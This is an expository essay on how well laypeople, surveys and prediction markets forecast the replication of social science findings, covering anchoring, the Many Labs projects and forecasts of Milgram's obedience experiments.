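Writing the plain descriptions for laypeople takes time and expertise. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, tested whether the descriptions were necessary by showing laypeople the original abstracts of 89 studies, with no explanation or translation.

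On average, the laypeople gave each of the 89 studies a better than 50% chance of replicating. This amounts to predicting that every study would replicate, which was right for about 36 of them (40%). Predicting failure every time would have been right for 60%.

The forecasters also ranked the studies poorly. The correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes was −0.18, so the studies they trusted more replicated slightly less often. This was not statistically significant, but with 89 studies the true correlation probably lies between about −0.37 and 0.03, so they are unlikely to have had a strong ability to tell which studies would replicate.

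The plain descriptions may have helped partly by showing what the participants actually did. The abstract of the clipboard paper, which Falkovich quotes, claims that touch may create an "ontological scaffold" for knowledge about other people. Few laypeople can say whether that is likely, but anyone can have an opinion about whether a heavy clipboard improves a job application.

The descriptions also leave out the researchers' case for their own result. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) compares the wording of papers that did and did not replicate, and raises the possibility that authors with weaker results try harder to persuade their readers. Wang and colleagues found that people trusted the more accessible abstracts more, although those studies replicated less often. Clear writing alone therefore does not help readers judge whether a finding will replicate. In the Amsterdam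 experiment, people with no stake in the findings rewrote them all in the same neutral style, so an attractive text could not make one finding more convincing than another.

The descriptions may also have contained hints. Hoogeveen and colleagues adapted them from those in the two replication projects, whose results were already public, and a writer who knows that a finding failed to replicate may unintentionally make it sound odder. The choice of findings may matter too, since the Amsterdam set came largely from journals that favor striking claims, and its least trusted findings were very strange. The modest correlation for the 2015 surprise ratings suggests that common sense is a weaker guide to more ordinary studies.

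The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A direct test would present the same studies to two similar groups, one reading abstracts and the other plain descriptions. More data on abstracts may come from *Guess the Replication*, an online game by Lukas and Jessica Röseler of the University of Münster. Players see the title and abstract of a study from FORRT's collection and guess whether the replication succeeded. The developers plan to publish the guesses for research.

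### Pooled results from four prediction markets

Gordon and colleagues combined the *Nature* and *Science* forecasts with those from three other projects, for a total of 103 findings. In each project, researchers answered a survey and then traded in a prediction market. The comparison of survey and market forecasts includes only people who did both.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market correct | Survey correct |
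|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 15 (38%) | 56% | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 (61%) | 75% | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 64% | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 (62%) | 63% | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 103 | 50 (49%) | 63% | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.58, more than twice the size of the 0.24 correlation for surprise ratings in the 2015 project. The *Nature* and *Science* findings were the easiest to predict. In experimental economics, the market did no better than predicting success every time.

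The market was much more reliable when it predicted failure than success. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, but so did about a third of those priced higher. Laypeople's forecasts did not show this imbalance, since nine of the ten findings they trusted most replicated. But those ten were only the findings on which they agreed, while the market's predictions of success include every finding priced at 0.50 or above.

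Across the four projects, traders overestimated the chance of success by 14 percentage points on average. The *Nature* and *Science* traders got the average almost exactly right, so subtracting 14 points from every market price would have made their forecasts worse. The overestimates came from the other three projects. In two of them, on psychology and economics, the replications had less power and probably missed some real effects. The third, Many Labs 2, counted a replication as a success only if the p value was below 0.0001.

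Markets predicted somewhat better than surveys, but the difference between 73% and 66% could be due to chance. Market prices differed more clearly from average survey answers in being further from 50% and having smaller errors. Much of this gap came from averaging the survey answers. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of respondents who thought a finding would replicate, the average survey error fell from 0.42 to 0.39, against 0.38 for the market. The market made 65% of its total improvement within the first hour.

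### How much the p value explains

Some of the information in the market prices was also in the original statistics. Of the findings with a p value of 0.005 or below, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A forecaster who predicted success only for findings that met this cut-off would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the market. The cut-off comes from an earlier proposal to tighten the standard for statistical significance, so nobody chose it to fit these data.

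Market prices still correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than this simple division did (0.46). This advantage disappeared in later work. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market in which the organisers set each opening price from the original p value. The opening prices classified 76% of the tested claims correctly and the final prices 69%. The set of claims was small, so this difference may well be due to chance, but trading did not improve the forecasts.

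In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 people forecast the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses from a US defence research programme. There was no earlier study of these hypotheses, so the forecasters had no original p values to use. The researchers found little evidence that anyone could predict the results. Even with only 22 hypotheses, a market as accurate as the pooled one would have had about an 80% chance of showing a significant correlation. The forecasts concerned a different kind of statistical analysis, which may have made them harder. But the result fits the idea that forecasters of replications get much of their accuracy from the original data.

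### A market that selected the replications

In all these projects, the organisers chose which studies to repeat before collecting forecasts. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used forecasts to choose most of the studies. They started with 41 experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. In the market, 162 researchers made 4,412 trades. The organisers had promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two more drawn at random. Without the random draw, traders would have had no reason to trade on studies that seemed likely to end up in the middle.

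Of the 26 studies, 14 replicated (54%). The prices separated them well, though less well than the organisers had expected:

| Studies | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 87% | 10 (83%) |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 30% | 4 (33%) |

The forecasts for both groups were close to the actual replication rates, with little sign of the optimism in the earlier markets. A third of the least trusted studies replicated, so a low price is a reason to doubt a finding but not to dismiss it. Because each group is small, the true rate for the low-priced studies could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51. It would probably have been lower across all 41 studies, because the organisers mostly tested those with the highest and lowest prices, whose outcomes should be easiest to predict.

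The market's Brier score was 0.188, and the survey the traders answered beforehand scored 0.202. A constant forecast of 54% would have scored about 0.249. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that a simple poll is cheaper than a market and almost as accurate.

The traders all had a doctorate or were studying for one, but they rated their knowledge of the studies' topics at an average of only 2.3 out of 7. Their forecasts were not clearly more accurate for the studies they knew more about. They relied more on general skills, such as reading statistics and judging whether a claim is plausible, than on knowledge of the subject.

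These skills did not extend to predicting the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the original authors feared that it had changed people's behaviour enough to affect the replications, so the organisers asked the forecasters how it would change each study's chances of replicating. Their answers had almost no correlation with which studies replicated (0.01).

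## Anchoring and other judgement effects that held against expectation

Some findings that sound absurd replicate consistently. The best known is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number that people see first pulls their later estimates towards it.

### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Before each question, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

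According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The participants did not know this, but they had no reason to think that the number was relevant to a question about the United Nations. Yet the 55-point gap between the two numbers produced a 20-point gap between the estimates. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

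Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and the first few are larger in the second version. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

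Few people would accept that a wheel had influenced their opinion, and participants could not tell from the experiment that it had. Each saw one number and gave one estimate, so they could not know what they would have estimated after a different spin. Someone who saw 65 and answered 45 had also moved 20 points away from the wheel's number, which probably felt like independent judgement. The effect appears only when researchers compare groups. Fischhoff's students, who could not ignore the ending of a story when he asked them to, similarly could not know what they would have judged without it.

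A reader who applied the common-sense rule to the wheel experiment would therefore have rejected it. Imagining oneself in the study, as Falkovich recommends, leads to the same conclusion, because people imagine themselves ignoring the wheel. The reversed-result check does not help either. Readers would find it absurd if high numbers led to low estimates, and obvious if the wheel made no difference. They would react in exactly the same way to the possible results of a precognition study, where the obvious answer, that there is no effect, was correct.

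### Thirteen effects in one session

In the first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested anchoring and 12 other effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Researchers collected 27 samples in laboratories and nine online. Eleven came from countries other than the United States, including Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Turkey. Every participant went through the same short studies in a web browser, mostly in random order. Experimenters in the laboratories did not know which version a participant was seeing, so their expectations could not influence the results the way they seem to have in the walking-speed experiment.

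Several of the effects concern the way a question is put:

- In the framing study, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the certain option when the description counts lives saved, and the gamble when it counts deaths.
- In the gambler's fallacy study, people imagined walking in on a man rolling dice. If they saw three sixes, they guessed that he had been rolling for longer than if they saw two sixes and a three.
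- In the answer-scale study, people reported watching more television if the options they could tick ran up to higher numbers.
- In the sunk-cost study, people said how likely they were to go to a football game in freezing weather. They were more willing if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

Two other studies tested priming. In the flag study, Americans estimated the time of day in four photographs, and half of the participants saw an American flag in two of the photographs. The original researchers had found that people who saw the flag gave more conservative answers about issues such as abortion and gun control. The title of their 2011 paper claims that a single exposure shifts people towards the Republicans for up to eight months. In the money study, people answered questions about themselves on a page with a faint picture of $100 bills in the background, which was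 supposed to make them more favourable to the existing social system.

In the imagined-contact study, people spent a minute imagining either meeting a Muslim stranger or walking outdoors, and then said how willing they were to talk to Muslims.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated, imagined contact replicated only weakly, and flag and money priming did not replicate. The table shows eight of the effects. The p values are estimates calculated from the confidence intervals that Klein and colleagues give for the original studies.

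| Effect | Original paper | Original effect (d) | Original p value | Many Labs effect (d) | Samples with a significant effect as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 1995 | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Gain or loss framing | 1981 | 1.13 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2009 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Answer scales | 1985 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 67% |
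| Sunk costs | 2009 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Imagined contact | 2010 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 11% |
| Flag priming | 2011 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money priming | 2013 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 3% |

In Many Labs, anchoring was significant in every sample on all four questions, and the effects were larger than in the 1995 original. The comparison is rough because the 1995 figure is an average over 15 questions from a study in which the same people gave estimates more than once, whereas Many Labs compared two randomly assigned groups.

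The Many Labs version was also less strange than the wheel. Participants received a number that was much too high or much too low, then estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born each day in the United States. Someone who gets a number from a researcher may reasonably take it as a hint. The project is therefore very strong evidence that starting numbers influence estimates, but weaker evidence that obviously random numbers influence them.

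Klein and colleagues did not report surprise ratings, so which claims were surprising is a matter of judgement. Few people would be surprised that Americans agree more with a quotation if they think George Washington said it than if they think Osama bin Laden did, and this effect replicated. But anchoring, flag priming and money priming are all claims that something irrelevant changes people's answers, and a reader who doubted all three would have been wrong about anchoring.

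The comparison is useful because the same people, in the same session, showed anchoring effects but not priming effects. Critics of a failed replication often suspect careless replicators or inattentive participants, but inattentive participants would not have shown such large anchoring effects, so those explanations do not work here. The other studies in the session did not spoil the priming either, since Klein and colleagues also found no effect among people who did the priming task first.

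### Differences between samples

The project also tested whether findings hold in some places and fail in others, which Van Bavel and colleagues later proposed as a reason for the failed replications of 2015. Klein and colleagues found that 75% of the variation in effect sizes was associated with which effect was being studied, and 0.5% with which sample was tested. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and elsewhere. The samples came mostly from Western, educated populations, so larger cultural differences might still matter.

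The effects that varied between samples were mostly the strong ones. The anchoring effect varied much more when people estimated the population of Chicago than when they estimated the number of babies born in a day. Klein and colleagues suggest that the samples differed in how much they knew about Chicago, Everest and New York. This makes sense, since someone who knows the answer doesn't need a starting number, while hardly anyone knows how many babies are born in a day. The births question also produced the largest effect of the four.

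A single laboratory could easily have got a misleading result for the weaker effects. Sunk costs reached significance in only half of the samples, and the norm of reciprocity in 36%. (In the reciprocity study, people are more willing to admit another country's reporters if they have just said that the other country should admit theirs.) The combined data indicate that both effects are real, but a forecaster who expected them to hold would often have been wrong about a single small replication. Imagined contact is an extreme case, because an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.13 requires about 930 people in each group, and the interval around the original estimate implies that the whole original study had only about 33.

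The success rate of ten out of 13 is not a base rate for psychology, because Klein and colleagues chose short, simple studies and included some effects they knew to be highly replicable. In the larger follow-up, *Many labs 2* (2018), 15 of 28 findings replicated by the usual criterion.

### Why anchoring held and the priming effects did not

One possible explanation is that readers can reproduce anchoring on themselves. Yudkowsky's post *Anchoring and Adjustment* invites them to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 in five seconds. A reader who guesses 1,000 learns that he badly underestimated, but not what he would have guessed if the sequence had started with 8, so he hasn't seen the effect.

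Tversky and Kahneman also describe errors that people can notice in themselves. Asked how many different committees of two people can be formed from a group of ten, people gave a median estimate of 70. For committees of eight, they gave 20. The two numbers must be equal, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, and the correct answer is 45. Anyone who feels that there are more possible committees of two has reproduced the finding. Flag priming can't be checked this way, because the effect is supposed to happen without people noticing. Noticing an effect in oneself is therefore some evidence for it, but failing to notice it is little evidence against it. Whether effects that people can notice in themselves replicate more often is conjecture, because nobody has sorted a large set of findings this way and compared the outcomes.

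A second explanation is that anchoring involves fewer steps between cause and outcome. The participant sees a number and gives another one moments later. For the flag to change someone's view of abortion, the person has to register it while thinking about the time of day, it has to bring to mind ideas about America, those ideas have to lean towards the Republicans, and they have to affect opinions the person has probably held for years. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of working, all four would work only 24% of the time.

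People tend to overestimate the probability of such chains, and Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring was the reason. Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. They seem to have started from 90% and not come down far enough. A reader who finds each step of a priming theory reasonable may likewise be too confident in the whole theory.

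The results of Many Labs 1 fit this explanation well. Eight of the ten effects that replicated came from changing the question, its answer options or the question just before it on the same subject. The other two concerned attitudes to mathematics and involved no treatment. The two effects that failed to replicate relied on a background image to change opinions on a different subject. Imagined contact, in which people imagined meeting a Muslim and then answered questions about Muslims, falls between the two groups and had a small effect. But such a pattern is easy to find in 13 effects once the results are known, so these results suggest the explanation but do not test it.

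The flag researchers did propose one test of the chain, which was that the flag might work better on people who identify strongly with being American, or who see the typical American as Republican or conservative. Klein and colleagues asked participants about this at the end of the session. Allowing the flag's effect to vary with each answer explained less than an extra 0.1% of the differences in people's political views, so the flag did not work noticeably better on the people it was expected to affect most.

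The data do not support a third explanation, that the effects that held were larger in the original studies. Money priming and imagined contact had original effects of 0.80 and 0.86, while sunk costs, which held, had only 0.23. Answer scales and flag priming both had original effects of 0.50, but in replication the effect was 0.49 for answer scales and 0.03 for flag priming.

The original p values were a better guide to which effects would replicate than the published effect sizes. The two priming effects and imagined contact, which failed, had p values between about 0.02 and 0.05. Among the effects that replicated and have a published effect size, only sunk costs had a weaker p value, at about 0.10, and the next weakest was the gambler's fallacy, at about 0.01. The priming effects were large but had weak p values because the samples were small. The confidence intervals imply about 30 people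 for money priming and 65 for flag priming, and significant results from studies that small are usually inflated. A reader who followed Lindsay's advice to be wary of p values above 0.01 or 0.02 would have rightly doubted the three failed effects and wrongly doubted sunk costs, though common sense could have corrected that mistake.

The last explanation is that other researchers had already repeated the effects that held. The dates fit this, since all ten effects that replicated came from papers published between 1936 and 2009, and the other three from papers published between 2010 and 2013. Sunk costs had a weak p value in the 2009 paper, but the idea dates back to at least a 1968 study, and the football question adapted one from 1985. However, age is only a stand-in for independent repetitions, which nobody has counted for these 13 effects. The organisers also chose some old effects knowing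 they were reliable. And ego depletion had nearly 200 supporting comparisons before the large tests found almost nothing, so many small, selectively published successes are not enough. Repetition should help when the researchers would also have published a failure.

### Forecasts for 28 classic findings

Anchoring is a famous effect, so it helps to know how well people can tell which famous effects are reliable. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. The replications came from Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong, where students repeat well-known studies in social psychology and decision making as part of their courses. Half of the 28 original papers had more than about 1,000 citations.

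Researchers signed up through academic mailing lists and social media. They could read the original articles, the plans for the replications and a short summary of each study. In a survey, they estimated each finding's chance of replicating, then they traded for two weeks with $50 of the organisers' money. The first round, in December 2019, had 64 traders and 12 findings, and the second, in September 2020, had 50 traders and 16 findings. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

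Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated (57%). The average market price was 70% and the average survey forecast 65%, so both were too optimistic.

| | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 70% | 65% |
| Correct predictions | 18 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Correlation with outcomes | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right for 16 of the 28, and the forecasters got only two more right than that. A constant forecast of 57% would have had a Brier score of 0.245, hardly worse than the survey's, though nobody knew beforehand that 57% would replicate. The correlations were lower than in the four earlier projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled. With so few findings, the true correlation for the market could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69, and for the survey it could be zero. The market's correlation was 0.08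 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, but the difference could be due to chance.

The forecasters' typical mistake was to expect a classic finding to replicate when it did not. Classics that replicated against expectation, as anchoring did, were rare or absent. The market got two more predictions right than a forecaster who always predicts success, so the findings priced below 50% must have included exactly two more failures than successes. Prices averaged 70%, and most were within 17 points of that, so probably only two to four findings were priced below 50%. So at least nine of the market's ten wrong predictions were probably about findings that traders expected to replicate but that failed. The correlation implies an average price of about 76% for the findings that replicated and about 62% for those that failed. In the survey, the two averages were about 67% and 62%.

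Someone relying on common sense would probably have made the same mistake. The lowest market price was 35%, so the traders considered none of the findings absurd, and a rule against trusting absurd findings would have flagged few of them. Familiarity may have made the forecasts worse. Many of the forecasters came from the mailing list of a society for research on decision making, and people who have known a result since they were students find it hard to judge how likely it once seemed.

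The group's own record may also have encouraged them. Feldman (2019), in *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, had reported 23 successful replications, seven likely failures, and nine mixed or inconclusive results. Anyone who had seen that tally in May 2019 had reason to expect most of the next set to replicate.

The organisers also told the forecasters that each replication would have at least a 95% chance of detecting the original effect. If the published effects had been accurate, about 27 of the 28 replications should have succeeded. Tversky and Kahneman had warned of this kind of optimism in 1974. The experienced research psychologists they questioned put too much faith in small samples and "grossly overestimated the replicability of such results". A forecaster who starts from the published effect and adjusts downwards will tend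 to stop too soon, as people did when they started from the number on the wheel.

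## Milgram's obedience experiment and the predictions made about it

Klein and colleagues had no surprise ratings for anchoring, but Stanley Milgram, then a psychologist at Yale University, collected people's numerical predictions for his obedience experiment. In *Obedience to Authority*, his 1974 book about the research, he complained that critics often call social science findings self-evident, although researchers rarely know what people expected beforehand. The predictions he collected avoid the hindsight bias that made the results of *The American Soldier* seem obvious.

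### The procedure and the result

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described the first version. He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. He paid them $4.50 each and told them they could keep it whatever happened. Each man met a second volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who was secretly working for Milgram. The session then went as follows:

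1. The two men drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner.
2. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
3. The teacher received a real shock of 45 volts as a sample. The learner never received any.
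4. The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30, from 15 to 450 volts. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches said only "XXX".
5. The learner, following a script, gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded once more at 315 volts, then went quiet.
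6. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen men refused to go on between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 (65%) continued to 450. The average highest shock was 405 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter.

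### What people predicted

Milgram first asked 14 Yale psychology students in their final year to predict the result after reading a detailed description of the experiment. Later, at lectures on obedience, he described the experiment without giving the result and asked for predictions from the audiences, including psychiatrists, college students and middle-class adults.

| Who | Question | Forecast |
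|---|---|---|
| 14 psychology students | Where would each of 100 Americans of varied occupations stop? | 1.2% would reach 450 volts (range 0% to 3%) |
| Milgram's colleagues, informally | How far would people go? | Few if any beyond 240 volts |
| Psychiatrists | Where would each of 100 Americans stop? | Most by 150 volts; about 4% would reach 300 and one in 1,000 would reach 450 |
| All 110 people at the lectures | Where would you stop yourself? | Everyone would refuse at some point |

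The other groups at the lectures also expected no more than 1% or 2% of participants to finish. The students predicted, on average, that about one man in 80 would finish, but 26 of the 40 men in Milgram's experiment did.

The psychiatrists were judging a slightly different version of the experiment, in which the learner also protests aloud. He grunts at 75 volts, demands to be released at 150 and screams by 270. The number of people who finished hardly changed, although the protests should make people stop sooner. In his magazine article *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram compared the psychiatrists' forecast with a group in which 25 of 40 people went to the end.

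Milgram gathered these forecasts himself, from small groups, and large errors in them made his result look more important. His accounts also differ on the timing. In the article he wrote that he sought predictions before the experiments, but it is odd that people were already coming to hear him lecture on obedience. If some of the audience had heard about the results, though, that should have raised their forecasts, as should the hint given by a lecture on obedience.

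Better evidence comes from Poland, where Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 adults a six-minute presentation of the procedure. The 475 who had never heard of the experiment thought the average person would stop at 161 volts, close to the psychiatrists' prediction. So the underestimate does not depend on Milgram's choice of audience or his description of the experiment.

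### Why the forecasts missed

Milgram thought that the forecasters had focused on character and given little weight to the situation, including the teacher's promise to help, the prestige of Yale, the experimenter's calm insistence and the awkwardness of walking out. In his view, they assumed that most people are decent and that decent people act on their values unless someone forces them, so only a rare sadist would continue to the last shock.

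Forecasters also relied on their own feelings. One person at the lectures said he would stop at 90 volts because he was frightened of shocks and could not hurt a stranger. Falkovich's advice to imagine taking part in the study fails here too, because people imagine the learner's pain much more vividly than the pressure to continue.

The procedure also divides the decision to give a stranger 450 volts into 30 smaller ones. Someone with a 98.6% chance of pressing each switch has a 65% chance of pressing all 30. If the chance at each switch is 86%, only about 1% of people press all 30, the share the students predicted. The real refusals were not spread evenly across the switches, and all came after the learner pounded on the wall. But the teacher had to decide only whether to give 15 volts more than last time, while a forecaster may ask whether a person would give a stranger 450 volts.

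In 1963 Milgram suggested another explanation for the wrong predictions, that a written description could not convey what the experiment was like. This can account for only part of the error, because colleagues who watched through a one-way mirror and knew every detail also kept expecting participants to stop earlier than they did.

The Psychologist reports that a researcher named Russell went through the archives and found that Milgram had refined his method by trial and error in pilot tests until it produced a high rate of obedience. Forecasters who did not know this were predicting behaviour in a set-up that was unusually effective at producing obedience. But some of Milgram's changes were meant to reduce obedience. In one pilot the learner gave no sign of distress, and according to Scientific American almost every teacher went to 450 volts. Milgram then added protests so that some people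 would stop, and wrote that participants had obeyed more than he had expected.

### Knowing the result and still expecting to do better

Grzyb and Dolinski also asked participants where they themselves would stop. On average, participants expected to stop earlier than the average person would, and so did the 89 who already knew of Milgram's work.

| Participants | "The average person would stop at" | "I would stop at" |
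|---|---|---|
| 475 who had not heard of the experiment | 161 volts | 94 volts |
| 89 who had heard of it | 203 volts | 111 volts |

Compared with people who did not know of the experiment, those who did gave a clearly higher estimate for others but only a slightly higher one for themselves. The difference in their estimates for themselves was not statistically significant.

Even their forecast for others was about half the 405 volts of the 1963 experiment. The comparison is a little unfair because the question was about studies around the world, and some versions produce much less obedience. Still, people who have heard of a surprising result seem to adjust their expectations only partway towards it.

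### Partial replications

Researchers can no longer repeat the whole experiment, because ethics committees would not accept so much distress. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, noted that Jerry Burger's 2009 version was the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States in several decades.

To make a replication ethically acceptable, Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released. He found that 70% of his participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's corresponding version. With about 40 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. About four in five of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts went on to the end. If the same had been true of Burger's, about 55% would have finished, but this is an extrapolation, and ethics committees would not allow a direct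 test.

The usual definition of a successful replication, a significant effect in the original direction, does not fit Milgram's first experiment well because the experiment had no comparison group. Researchers can only compare rates of obedience, so it is important that they count the same behavior.

In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used Burger's shortened procedure in Poland. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% of the 80 participants pressed all ten switches. This rate is not directly comparable to Burger's 70%, because in Milgram's script the learner does not demand to be released until after the tenth shock. Burger counted people who were prepared to continue after hearing that demand, while the Polish participants could press all ten switches before hearing it. Only Burger's figure therefore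 contradicts the psychiatrists, who expected most people to stop by 150 volts.

Two later replications found similar behaviour. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, removed the learner's demand for release, screened out people who coped badly with stress, and told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. In the usual role, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, as did 31 of 40 others who had first spent eight minutes teaching the learner the material. That difference could be due to chance, although the experimenter had to prod the second group more often. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that people were as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

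Other researchers have used simulations to avoid the ethical problem. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) had 14 professional actors develop characters and go through five versions of Milgram's experiment, and a 2018 experiment used a learner in virtual reality. These are weaker tests, since an actor may play a character who is more or less obedient than the actor is, and people may treat a computer-generated victim differently from a real one.

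### Did participants believe in the shocks?

Researchers disagree about what the experiment means, but they mostly agree that many people continued. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. The rate depended heavily on the set-up. It was 40% when the learner sat in the same room, and lower still when the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate. The famous 65% is therefore towards the high end, and across the 21 versions more people refused than finished. But 43.6% is still more than 30 times the students' forecast.

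The main objection to Milgram's conclusions is that some participants saw through the deception. Gina Perry and colleagues studied his unpublished data. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), they concluded that participants were "variously convinced and unconvinced" and behaved accordingly. They see empathy and defiance as the dominant reactions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews the experimenter recorded immediately after the sessions, 46 of them with people who had gone to the end. *The Psychologist* reports that most participants doubted anyone had been seriously harmed.

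Milgram had reported the opposite. When he asked the 40 men in the first experiment how painful the last shocks were, their average rating was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenter had told participants that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, so someone could believe in the pain and still doubt the harm. People who have just done something shameful also have a reason to say that they never thought it was serious. And it is hard to see why so many men would tremble and stutter if they were sure it was an act.

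Disbelief in the shocks would matter to the forecasts, because the forecasters were predicting what people would do to a victim they thought was real. But disbelief would have to be extremely common to make the forecasts accurate. Suppose only a quarter of the 26 obedient men believed in the shocks, while all 14 who refused did. Then six or seven of about 20 believers went to the end, or roughly a third, and the forecasts would still have been badly wrong.

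### Why they continued

Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. His data support this only in part. When he asked participants to divide the responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. But he asked them afterward, and they may have felt differently while giving the shocks.

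Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set out a rival account in 2012 in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. They think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific mission, not because they obeyed blindly. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked 32 social psychologists and 96 students to read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and rate how far each would make people identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions that raters thought encouraged identification with the experimenter.

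Supporters of this account also point to the experimenter's prods. The first three are more like requests, while the fourth is a plain order and reportedly always led to refusal, which is strange if people were obeying orders. But only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, so they were the most likely to refuse whatever the experimenter said.

Grzyb and Dolinski raise stronger objections to the identification account. The social psychologists expected people in one of Milgram's best-known versions to identify more with the learner, yet about as many went to the end as in the first experiment. Obedience was also just as high in a study that presented the memory test as commercial market research, which gave participants no scientific mission to believe in. Hollander and Turowetz found little sign of commitment to such a mission in the interviews.

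Recordings of the sessions support the same conclusion. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 of them. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the people who went to the end followed this procedure every time. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who later refused, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. If they had been devoted to research on memory, they would have wanted the learner to hear the question.

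Timing may explain part of that gap, since violations became more common as the protests grew louder, and people who refused had left before the later stages. Kaposi and Sumeghy also acknowledge that the recordings cannot show whether people broke the rules out of panic, forgetfulness or a wish to get it over with. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'* describes an earlier study of the recordings by Hollander, which found that many people who eventually complied had resisted in the same ways as those who refused.

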